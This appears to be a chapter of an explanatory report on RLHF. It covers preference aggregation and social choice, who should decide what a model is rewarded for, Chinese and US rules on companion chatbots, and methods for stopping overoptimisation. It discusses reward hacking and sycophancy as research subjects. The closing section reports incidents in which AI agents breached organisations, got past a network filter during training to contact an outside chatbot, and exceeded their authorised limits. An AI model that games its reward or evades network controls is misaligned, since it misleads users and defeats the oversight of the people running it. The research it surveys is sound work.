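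Users influence the reward only if they react. At Meta, the few people who gave hearts influenced the assistant that everybody else used.

### Why averaging raters is already a decision

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and that the reward model learns this perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A then scores about 0.41 higher than B. How often the best possible model gives A depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty, and on how often the starting model gave each answer.

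| Starting share of answer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, a β of 1 reproduces the raters' split and a β of 0.1 almost eliminates the minority's answer, though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases. If the starting model favours B, even a β of 1 gives the majority's answer only 27% of the time.

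Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse this effect and call its extreme form preference collapse. They compared pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The models often gave nearly all the probability to one answer in a pair, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. One likely reason is that the answers differ in length. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each word, so a long answer usually starts out much less probable than a short one, and the KL penalty preserves this imbalance.

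Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, which in theory makes the model match the reward model's preferences exactly. On its own, the term produced broken text, including one answer that repeated the word "thank" over and over. Applying it only to answers that were already reasonably likely under the starting model reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

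However, it is not obvious that a model should match the split in raters' preferences. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, as the raters do, a model that gives A at random 60% of the time and B otherwise will give 52% of users the answer they prefer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving A raises this to 60%, but the same 40% never get the answer they prefer.

Which outcome is better depends on what A and B are. If the question is a sum and B is the wrong total, the 40% of raters who preferred B should have no influence. If it asks how to arrange a funeral and the answers follow two religious traditions, always giving A would be a poor result. A 60–40 split looks the same in the data either way, so somebody has to decide which kind of question it is. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that for text that mainly affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight.

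### The voting rule inside a reward model

With more than two answers, developers also need a rule for combining people's rankings. Social choice theory studies such rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which 23 people rank three answers to show how much the rule matters.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
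|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner from these rankings.

| Voting rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place and one for a second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant run-off | Drop the answer with the fewest first places, then compare the other two | A, by 12 votes to 11 |
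| Ranked pairs | Compare answers two at a time, and if the majorities form a circle, ignore the narrowest | B |

Designers of reward models don't choose among these options, but the standard training method has the effect of selecting one. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, which is based on how often, on average, raters prefer an answer to the others. In this example training would favour C, which only six of the 23 people put first. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, conditions that real training meets only roughly.

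The Borda count is sensitive to near-duplicates. In the 60–40 example, suppose the developers add a third answer, C, which is a slightly clumsier wording of B. Out of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B wins even though 60% of raters prefer A. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-duplicates may be common among a chatbot's possible answers. The choice of which answers to show raters can therefore affect the result as much as the choice of raters.

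The Borda count also mostly ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. If hearing about the grants leaves 80 students one point worse off each and 20 students 20 points better off each, the group gains 320 points overall. The comparisons still go 80 to 20 against the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings favours people with extreme views.

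Raters who understand the rule for combining their scores can exploit it. Conitzer and colleagues describe three raters scoring an answer out of 10, where two give it a 6 and one thinks it deserves a 3. The average is 5. If the dissenter gives it a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 that this rater wanted. The median, or middle score, would be 6 in both cases. The Borda count also gives raters reasons to misreport their preferences.

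Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose an aggregation rule deliberately and consider who gives feedback and in what form. They expect this to make systems fairer, catch errors that a narrower group would miss, and win wider acceptance. But in the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking breaks at least one reasonable-sounding condition, unless it copies one person's ranking. Most rules, including the Borda count, break the condition that the group's choice between A and B should depend only on how people compare A with B, which is why a clumsier version of B could change the winner.

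Elections are an imperfect model for RLHF. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of answers and changes as developers collect ratings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also accepts that classical social choice theory misses features specific to alignment. These objections make it harder to apply particular theorems from that theory to RLHF, but developers still need some rule for turning conflicting ratings into one score.

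### The case for letting developers decide

One view is that the company should decide and publish its rules. It is easier to hold a company responsible for a written rule than for thousands of anonymous ratings. The company can also keep its rules consistent and change them quickly when they fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles make a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate than the "opaque choices" of crowd-workers. For example, a reader can quote a sentence in the Model Spec and object to it.

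The main objection is that publishing a rule gives nobody outside the company a vote on it. Readers also can't see how the document influences training if the company doesn't publish the weights. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) concedes the point about authority in its opening, which states that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone.

### Asking a representative public

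A second view is that a representative sample of the people affected should decide. People who disagree about the right rules might still accept the outcome of a fair procedure, just as losing voters usually accept the result of an election. Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, tested whether such a procedure could work.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot study with them had produced unusable data. Participants used Polis, an online tool for large discussions, to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot. After 30 votes they could add rules of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

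To protect minorities, the team used software to sort participants into two groups by voting pattern, then scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 0.19. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% and 80% support would narrowly miss it.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's published list. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad behaviour to avoid.

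The two models performed about equally well on knowledge and mathematics tests, and raters found little difference in helpfulness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks information. It also answered some questions that the model trained on Anthropic's list refused. For example, when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real.

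The trial showed that public input can produce a usable model, but the researchers still made many decisions. They wrote the 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's principles. They removed proposals that their training method could not carry out, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. They set the cut-off so that the public's list contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They had no direct test of whether either model followed its principles, and they did not ask participants what should happen when two principles conflict.

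OpenAI has kept more control over its own consultations, deciding for itself which public advice to take. In early 2025 it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August it published a survey comparing the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec. They largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary account, puts the agreement at 80%, and Longterm Wiki adds that OpenAI deferred some proposals and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. High agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people can broadly support a rule against dishonesty without agreeing on how an assistant should answer the grieving woman.

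The strongest objection to public deliberation is that it can become majority rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises this objection to Anthropic's trial. The two-group score reduces the risk, but it protects only minorities large and distinctive enough for the software to identify as a group. A religious minority of 2% spread across both groups would have almost no effect on the score. The participants were also all American, though many people who use AI assistants live elsewhere.

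### Letting each user choose

If the 60% who prefer A could have A and the 40% who prefer B could have B, everyone would get the answer they prefer, whereas only 60% do when the model always gives A. This is the best argument for letting users set their own assistant's behaviour within limits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to something like this, with more customisation but continued guardrails against real harm.

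The PRISM project by Kirk and colleagues gives some idea of how much people differ. In late 2023, its 1,500 participants answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI, and wrote a short set of instructions for one. They then held live conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what counts as a good answer, because they wanted participants' own views. They recorded 8,011 conversations and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

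Participants largely agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread widely across the scale. Many people would therefore use a setting for values, and many others would not care about it.

People may also choose settings that don't match what they like in practice. Kirk and colleagues found that how important participants rated a quality in a survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. They caution that the models, topics or task design may explain part of the gap. The sample was broad but mostly white, Western and educated, and everyone spoke English.

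Personal choice doesn't remove the need for a shared decision, because somebody has to set the limits. One person's assistant also affects other people. The man with flu who wants antibiotics might choose an assistant that always helps him persuade his doctor, and his choice would contribute to resistant bacteria that infect his neighbours. Ouyang and colleagues note that models tailored to particular groups may still affect the rest of society. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems could divide people further, and that a national government may need to choose just one system.

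### Leaving it to experts

Experts have the strongest claim to decide what is rewarded when a question has a right answer that most raters can't check, as with the arguments and programs that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. A pharmacist, for example, would notice a dangerous dose that hurried raters would miss. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers could give experienced raters more weight, which breaks the usual principle that votes count equally.

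A large group can sometimes match an expert, because independent errors tend to cancel. If three raters each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, because the answer they are rating is persuasive but wrong, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Adding more raters then makes the result worse, so developers need to know which questions ordinary people usually get wrong.

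The main objection to relying on experts is that knowing the facts does not settle questions of value. An oncologist can estimate how long a patient is likely to live. Whether an assistant should volunteer that estimate to someone who asked only about a drug's side effects depends partly on what patients want to know, and patients differ. Developers also choose the experts and decide how to turn their knowledge into a reward. Training on Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, for example, made answers more complete but less accurate.

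PRISM suggests a division of labour in which experts check facts but have no special authority over values. Its participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, which experts are well placed to judge, but they disagreed over values. Many questions involve both, so someone still has to decide which parts are matters of fact and which are matters of value.

### What the law lets an assistant pursue

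Governments have mostly regulated what AI systems produce, but China has also begun to regulate the goals of some AI services. In April 2026, five Chinese government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, providers may not make it a goal of their service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. They also may not generate content that panders excessively to users, which comes close to a legal ban on sycophancy.

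The rules apply to services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship. *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, says they exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools that don't involve such interaction. So a general assistant seems to fall under them only if people use it for continuing emotional support, and the GPT-4o update showed that a general assistant can drift toward that use.

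Providers must submit a safety assessment to the authorities when they launch such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. They must also remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to AI. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that a reminder is mandatory after two hours of continuous use. It also reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main AI platforms, had recently suspended their AI agent features.

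Chen Liang, a law professor in Chongqing, told the *Economic Information Daily* that the rules discourage companies from pursuing extreme immersion and user loyalty. The fines look modest for large companies. *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ that cites Bloomberg, lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to 200,000 yuan for serious harm to life or health. Regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or close it, which would cost a large provider far more.

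A provider that sincerely aims only to satisfy its users could train an assistant on their ratings through RLHF and end up making them dependent. A ban on goals would not cover this case, because nobody at the company chose dependence as a goal. The ban on pandering content covers it better, because it concerns what the assistant does. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act has since February 2025 banned manipulative techniques that have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

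Early US state laws on companion chatbots concentrate on disclosure and safety. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on self-harm, requires regular reminders for users known to be minors, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. An earlier draft of the California bill also required operators to prevent chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to increase engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

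## When to stop optimising

A law can forbid a goal, but developers still have to decide how far to pursue the goals it allows. They can limit how hard training pushes on each answer, end the run, or remove a signal from the reward, as OpenAI did with the one that spread mentions of goblins. They can't make these choices from the reward alone, because it can keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

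### When the KL penalty fails

Developers usually set β, the strength of the KL penalty, by training several versions with different values and keeping the value that gives the best answers. A large β can prevent overoptimisation but also holds back useful changes. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the way the penalty applies to every word of an answer.

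*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a case where even a very large β would not help. The penalty discourages a model from giving answers that used to be rare, so its effect depends on how rare the extreme scores were. Human height has a light tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail, because some people are thousands of times richer than average.

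Suppose a reward model occasionally gives an answer far too high a score, and a trained model uses such answers to add 10 points to its average reward. It could give answers that score 1,000 in 1% of cases, or answers that score a million in 0.001% of cases. The table shows the KL divergence each option requires when the original model's chance of scoring above t was 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and when it was e^−t (a light tail).

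| Score of the overrated answers | How often the trained model gives them | Cost with a heavy tail | Cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the light tail, the KL divergence is about 10 nats either way. With the heavy tail, it shrinks towards zero as the answers become more extreme, and even a β of 1,000 would subtract only about 0.3 points from the gain of 10. The other 99.999% of answers would be the same as before training, so almost no user would see an improvement.

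Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward have a heavy tail, the average reward can grow without limit while quality stays at the starting model's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Aiming for a fixed KL distance from the starting model, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments, probably wouldn't help. The model could keep that distance constant and still raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme.

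The reward models they tested did not seem to have this problem. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a Llama model, with two open reward models. Most of the results looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that one of the reward models overrated. Responding with the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points. They could not search every possible text, and future reward models may have heavier tails.

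Under Kwa and colleagues' theory, weakening the KL penalty should keep improving answers if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, but Gao and colleagues saw quality peak and then decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are related, so that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad in other ways. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

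Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure but can introduce a new error. A stock-trading system trained on capped profits would have no incentive to account for very large gains or losses, which matter a great deal in finance.

### Taking a cautious score from several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which the models disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five on the same comparisons, giving each model a different random starting point and data order. They tried three ways of combining the five scores. Suppose the models score a plain answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a flattering one 8, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Averaging the scores would favour the flattering answer, 2.0 to 1.0, even though three of the five models score it lower.

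| Method | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.0 | −2.6 |

The average still favours flattery because one badly mistaken reward model outweighs the other four. The two cautious methods, taking the lowest score and subtracting the variance (a measure of disagreement), favour the plain answer. Taking the lowest score is simple but can hold back good answers, while subtracting the variance requires someone to choose how much disagreement should count.

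Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter judge in place of people and randomly reversed a quarter of its preferences to imitate disagreement among raters. When they kept the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious method led to overoptimisation, and final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced the decline in quality, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent the decline, and the final answers were noticeably worse. The cautious methods still helped with larger reward models and more data.

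Randomly reversing verdicts is an easy test for a group of reward models, because random mistakes tend to affect each model differently. Real raters share some mistakes, such as overvaluing length, and five reward models trained on their choices will all learn to overvalue it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not end reward hacking, because all the models in a group made similar errors. Groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they had the same weakness. Adding reward models therefore offers little protection against sycophancy that comes from the raters.

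Using five reward models also takes more computing resources than using one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as reward models that share most of their parameters, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several.

### Capping each signal at a threshold

When the reward combines several signals, each may stop being useful at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for these points first and then trained towards them. To find them, they trained a model on one signal at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded the score at which results on a separate evaluation began to fall, which they call the signal's proxy point.

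Because the signals were related, the best pair of thresholds differed from the two separate proxy points. The team estimated it by fitting a surface to results from all the runs. In the final training, the model had to reach each threshold while staying as close as possible to the starting model. The software adjusted each signal's weight during training, raising it when the score was below the threshold. In the best version, it also pushed the score back down when it went above.

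In the test, GPT-2 wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward signal measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Two versions of the method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The best version also held up better when trained for three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so developers would need to estimate them quite precisely.

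Moskovitz and colleagues had only two signals, and they used an average of other automatic scores to represent quality. They point out that the method needs at least some access to the real objective, which for a chat assistant would mean fresh human judgements. Their version that adjusts the thresholds during a single run saves computing time but still needs that access. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the procedure to a learned reward model, with a single threshold set by comparing the reward model's scores with a gold model's.

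### Accepting an answer that is good enough

A threshold on the average score can still allow some very bad answers. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, applies the threshold to each choice and accepts any option that is good enough. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable option to choose. In the earlier example, where a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, the plain answer scored 1, the padded one 2 and the flattery 8. A threshold of 2 accepts both the padded answer and the flattery.

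Suppose the assistant picks among answers that meet a reward threshold, in proportion to how often it gave them before training. With a threshold of 2, it would flatter about once in 1,000 answers, the same as with a reward capped at 2. With a threshold of 3, it would give only flattery. Kwa and colleagues found that, under this kind of rule, if errors in the reward have heavy tails, raising the threshold far enough returns average quality to its level before training.

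In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed setting the limit as a fraction of ordinary behaviour rather than as a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions it might ordinarily take by score and picks one at random from the best fraction.

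Suppose that fraction is 1%. Each answer in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely, and every other answer becomes impossible. If one ordinary answer in a million would cause serious harm, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's answers would. Expected harm is the sum of each answer's probability multiplied by its harm, so it too can rise at most 100-fold. In the business-plan example, a quantilizer would give flattery 1% of the time and the padded answer 99% of the time, whereas the best model at β = 0.5 gives flattery 98.7% of the time.

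Best-of-n sampling also limits how much more likely any answer can become. If an assistant writes 100 drafts and keeps the best, it can choose an answer only if that answer is among the drafts, so the answer can become at most 100 times as likely. The KL penalty sets no such limit for individual answers, because it restricts the average change.

The ceiling also limits the benefit. If one ordinary answer in a million contains a correct proof of a difficult theorem, a quantilizer set at 1% will produce such a proof at most once in 10,000 attempts. A smaller fraction allows more of both the proofs and the harm. According to the online explainer *explained simply quantilizers*, users can adjust the fraction to the risk they will accept, but the method is still theoretical.

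A quantilizer also gives little protection against common faults. If 1% of ordinary answers are flattering and those answers score highest, the top 1% could consist entirely of flattery. This matters for chat assistants because Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

### Ending a run when outside evidence turns

The most direct way to decide when to stop training is to pause at intervals and ask people to compare new answers with earlier ones. When their ratings start to fall, the developers stop and return to the best saved version. Moskovitz and colleagues call this simple but expensive. They note that with several reward signals there may be no single good moment to stop, because each becomes unreliable at a different time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding adversarial prompts, safety tests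 and checks on whether the model's confidence is justified.

New human ratings can show that a reward model has gone wrong, but only if raters notice the errors. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, human approval rose while correctness barely changed, so a developer who waited for approval to fall would have kept training. Tests with known answers would have shown the problem, but many requests to a chat assistant have no known answer.

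Miao and colleagues propose a warning signal that doesn't require new ratings. They train a reward model to discard information irrelevant to people's preferences, then compare its internal representations of new answers with those of the starting model's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited flaws in the reward model were extreme outliers. Developers can track the share of outliers and stop optimising when it rises. The measure detects answers that are unusual for the starting model, so it might not flag a model that flattered people from the start.

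Updating the reward model during the run might let developers stop later. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the assistant's internal states into the reward model and retrain only a small part of it at each step. Their assistant's win rate in comparisons rose by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a conversation test and by 6.3 points on summaries. But the method collects no new human judgements. It retrains the reward model on pairs made from the answers that model already scored highest and lowest, so it cannot detect a mistake that affects that ranking.

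### A stopping rule with a proof

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that needs a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, but no ratings during training. They treat each reward as a direction in a space of possible behaviours and measure a proxy's error as the angle between its direction and the true reward's. The angle is 0° when two rewards rank all behaviours the same way and 180° when they rank them in opposite orders.

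Early in training, the model can change in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Later it reaches limits, because it cannot do something more than 100% of the time, and it has to move in directions that raise the proxy more slowly. The rate of improvement therefore shows how far the model's path has turned away from the proxy's direction. If θ is the largest angle the proxy could be wrong by, the rule is to stop when

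proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × the fastest possible rate

With θ at 30°, training stops when the proxy reward is rising at less than half its fastest rate. If a better proxy reduces θ to 10°, training can continue until the rate falls to about 17% of its fastest. Beyond the stopping point, at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy would fall, and the developers cannot rule out that it is the one they care about.

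Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares that a simulated agent had to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most of the possible true rewards would still have been rising when the rule stopped the run. The loss was smaller when the proxy was more accurate.

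The guarantee fails if the real error is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. For a chat assistant, an estimate based on ratings would miss any mistake the raters share. The rule also requires developers to measure how often a model takes each action in each situation. For a language model, this would take a lot of computation and be imprecise. The rule is most useful where avoiding a decline matters more than getting the best result.

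### EvalStop

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for cloud platforms that train models for many customers at once. The platform evaluates each model at regular intervals and ends an RLHF run when the evaluation score falls twice in a row. It then keeps the best saved version and gives the computing power to other customers.

The evidence for EvalStop, a rule for stopping training early, comes only from simulated training curves. By design, 60% of the simulated RLHF runs peaked partway through and then declined, while the rest kept improving. EvalStop caught 99% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones, and 98% of the runs it stopped were declining. Ending every RLHF run at a fixed point instead stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. A rule based on training loss, the quantity that the training algorithm minimises, missed more than 60%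 of the declining runs.

These results depend on how noisy and how frequent the evaluations are. With very noisy scores, EvalStop caught only about 70% of the declining runs and ended 14% of the healthy runs early. EvalStop saved 24% of the planned computing with evaluations after every 5% of a run, but less than 1% with evaluations after every 30%.

The artificial runs had a clear peak between 55% and 75% of the way through, which is the pattern EvalStop is designed to detect. Zhang and colleagues list tests on real training records as the main missing evidence. EvalStop also needs an evaluation that measures the right thing. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it prepared the failed GPT-4o update, so the rule would have had no falling sycophancy score to act on.

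### Running the riskiest reward last

The order of training matters too. Chang and colleagues trained Amazon's Rufus-Air in stages ordered by how easily the model could exploit each reward, whatever form the reward took, so the learned preference reward came last. They used an AI judge early to train instruction following, because the model already followed instructions fairly well and had little room to fool the judge. They saw no serious hacking at that stage.

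Running a stage last doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters. Still, the final stage seems to have done little damage to the model's ability to search for information. Its scores went from 37.2 to 37.1 on one search test and from 54.0 to 51.4 on another, and stayed at 51.1 on a third. However, Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from experience with training and not from full comparisons, and these scores don't show how a different order of stages would have turned out.

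### When to withdraw a signal

Sometimes optimising a signal does harm from the start, and stopping earlier only limits the damage. In principle, the geometry used by Karwowski and colleagues can identify such signals. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the first steps of training improve both. If it is more than 90°, even the first steps reduce the true reward, and developers should remove the signal.

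Developers can approximate this test by training two copies of a model, one with the signal and one without, and comparing them using evidence that doesn't come from the signal. A signal that helps at first and then does harm is a candidate for a threshold. One version of Moskovitz and colleagues' method drops a signal's weight to zero once the score reaches its threshold and restores the weight if the score falls below it again.

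Taking a signal out of the reward may not remove its effects, as happened with the goblins in GPT-5.5. Developers who withdraw a signal also need to find and remove the training examples it influenced.

### Who can stop a run or a launch

In all these methods, people still choose β, the threshold, the fraction or the tests, and somebody needs the authority to act on the results. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch. That changes which evidence counts, but the company still makes the decision.

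A company can also change its own rules for stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

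Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning for safety reasons, not because answer quality was falling. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

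Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026). A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) says that on 20 September an AI agent in a training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated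 Press, September 2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

A rule such as EvalStop would have called for these pauses only if the models' test scores had also fallen. An agent that gets past a network filter may be doing better than ever on its assigned task. Safety tests can also stop a launch after training has finished. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.
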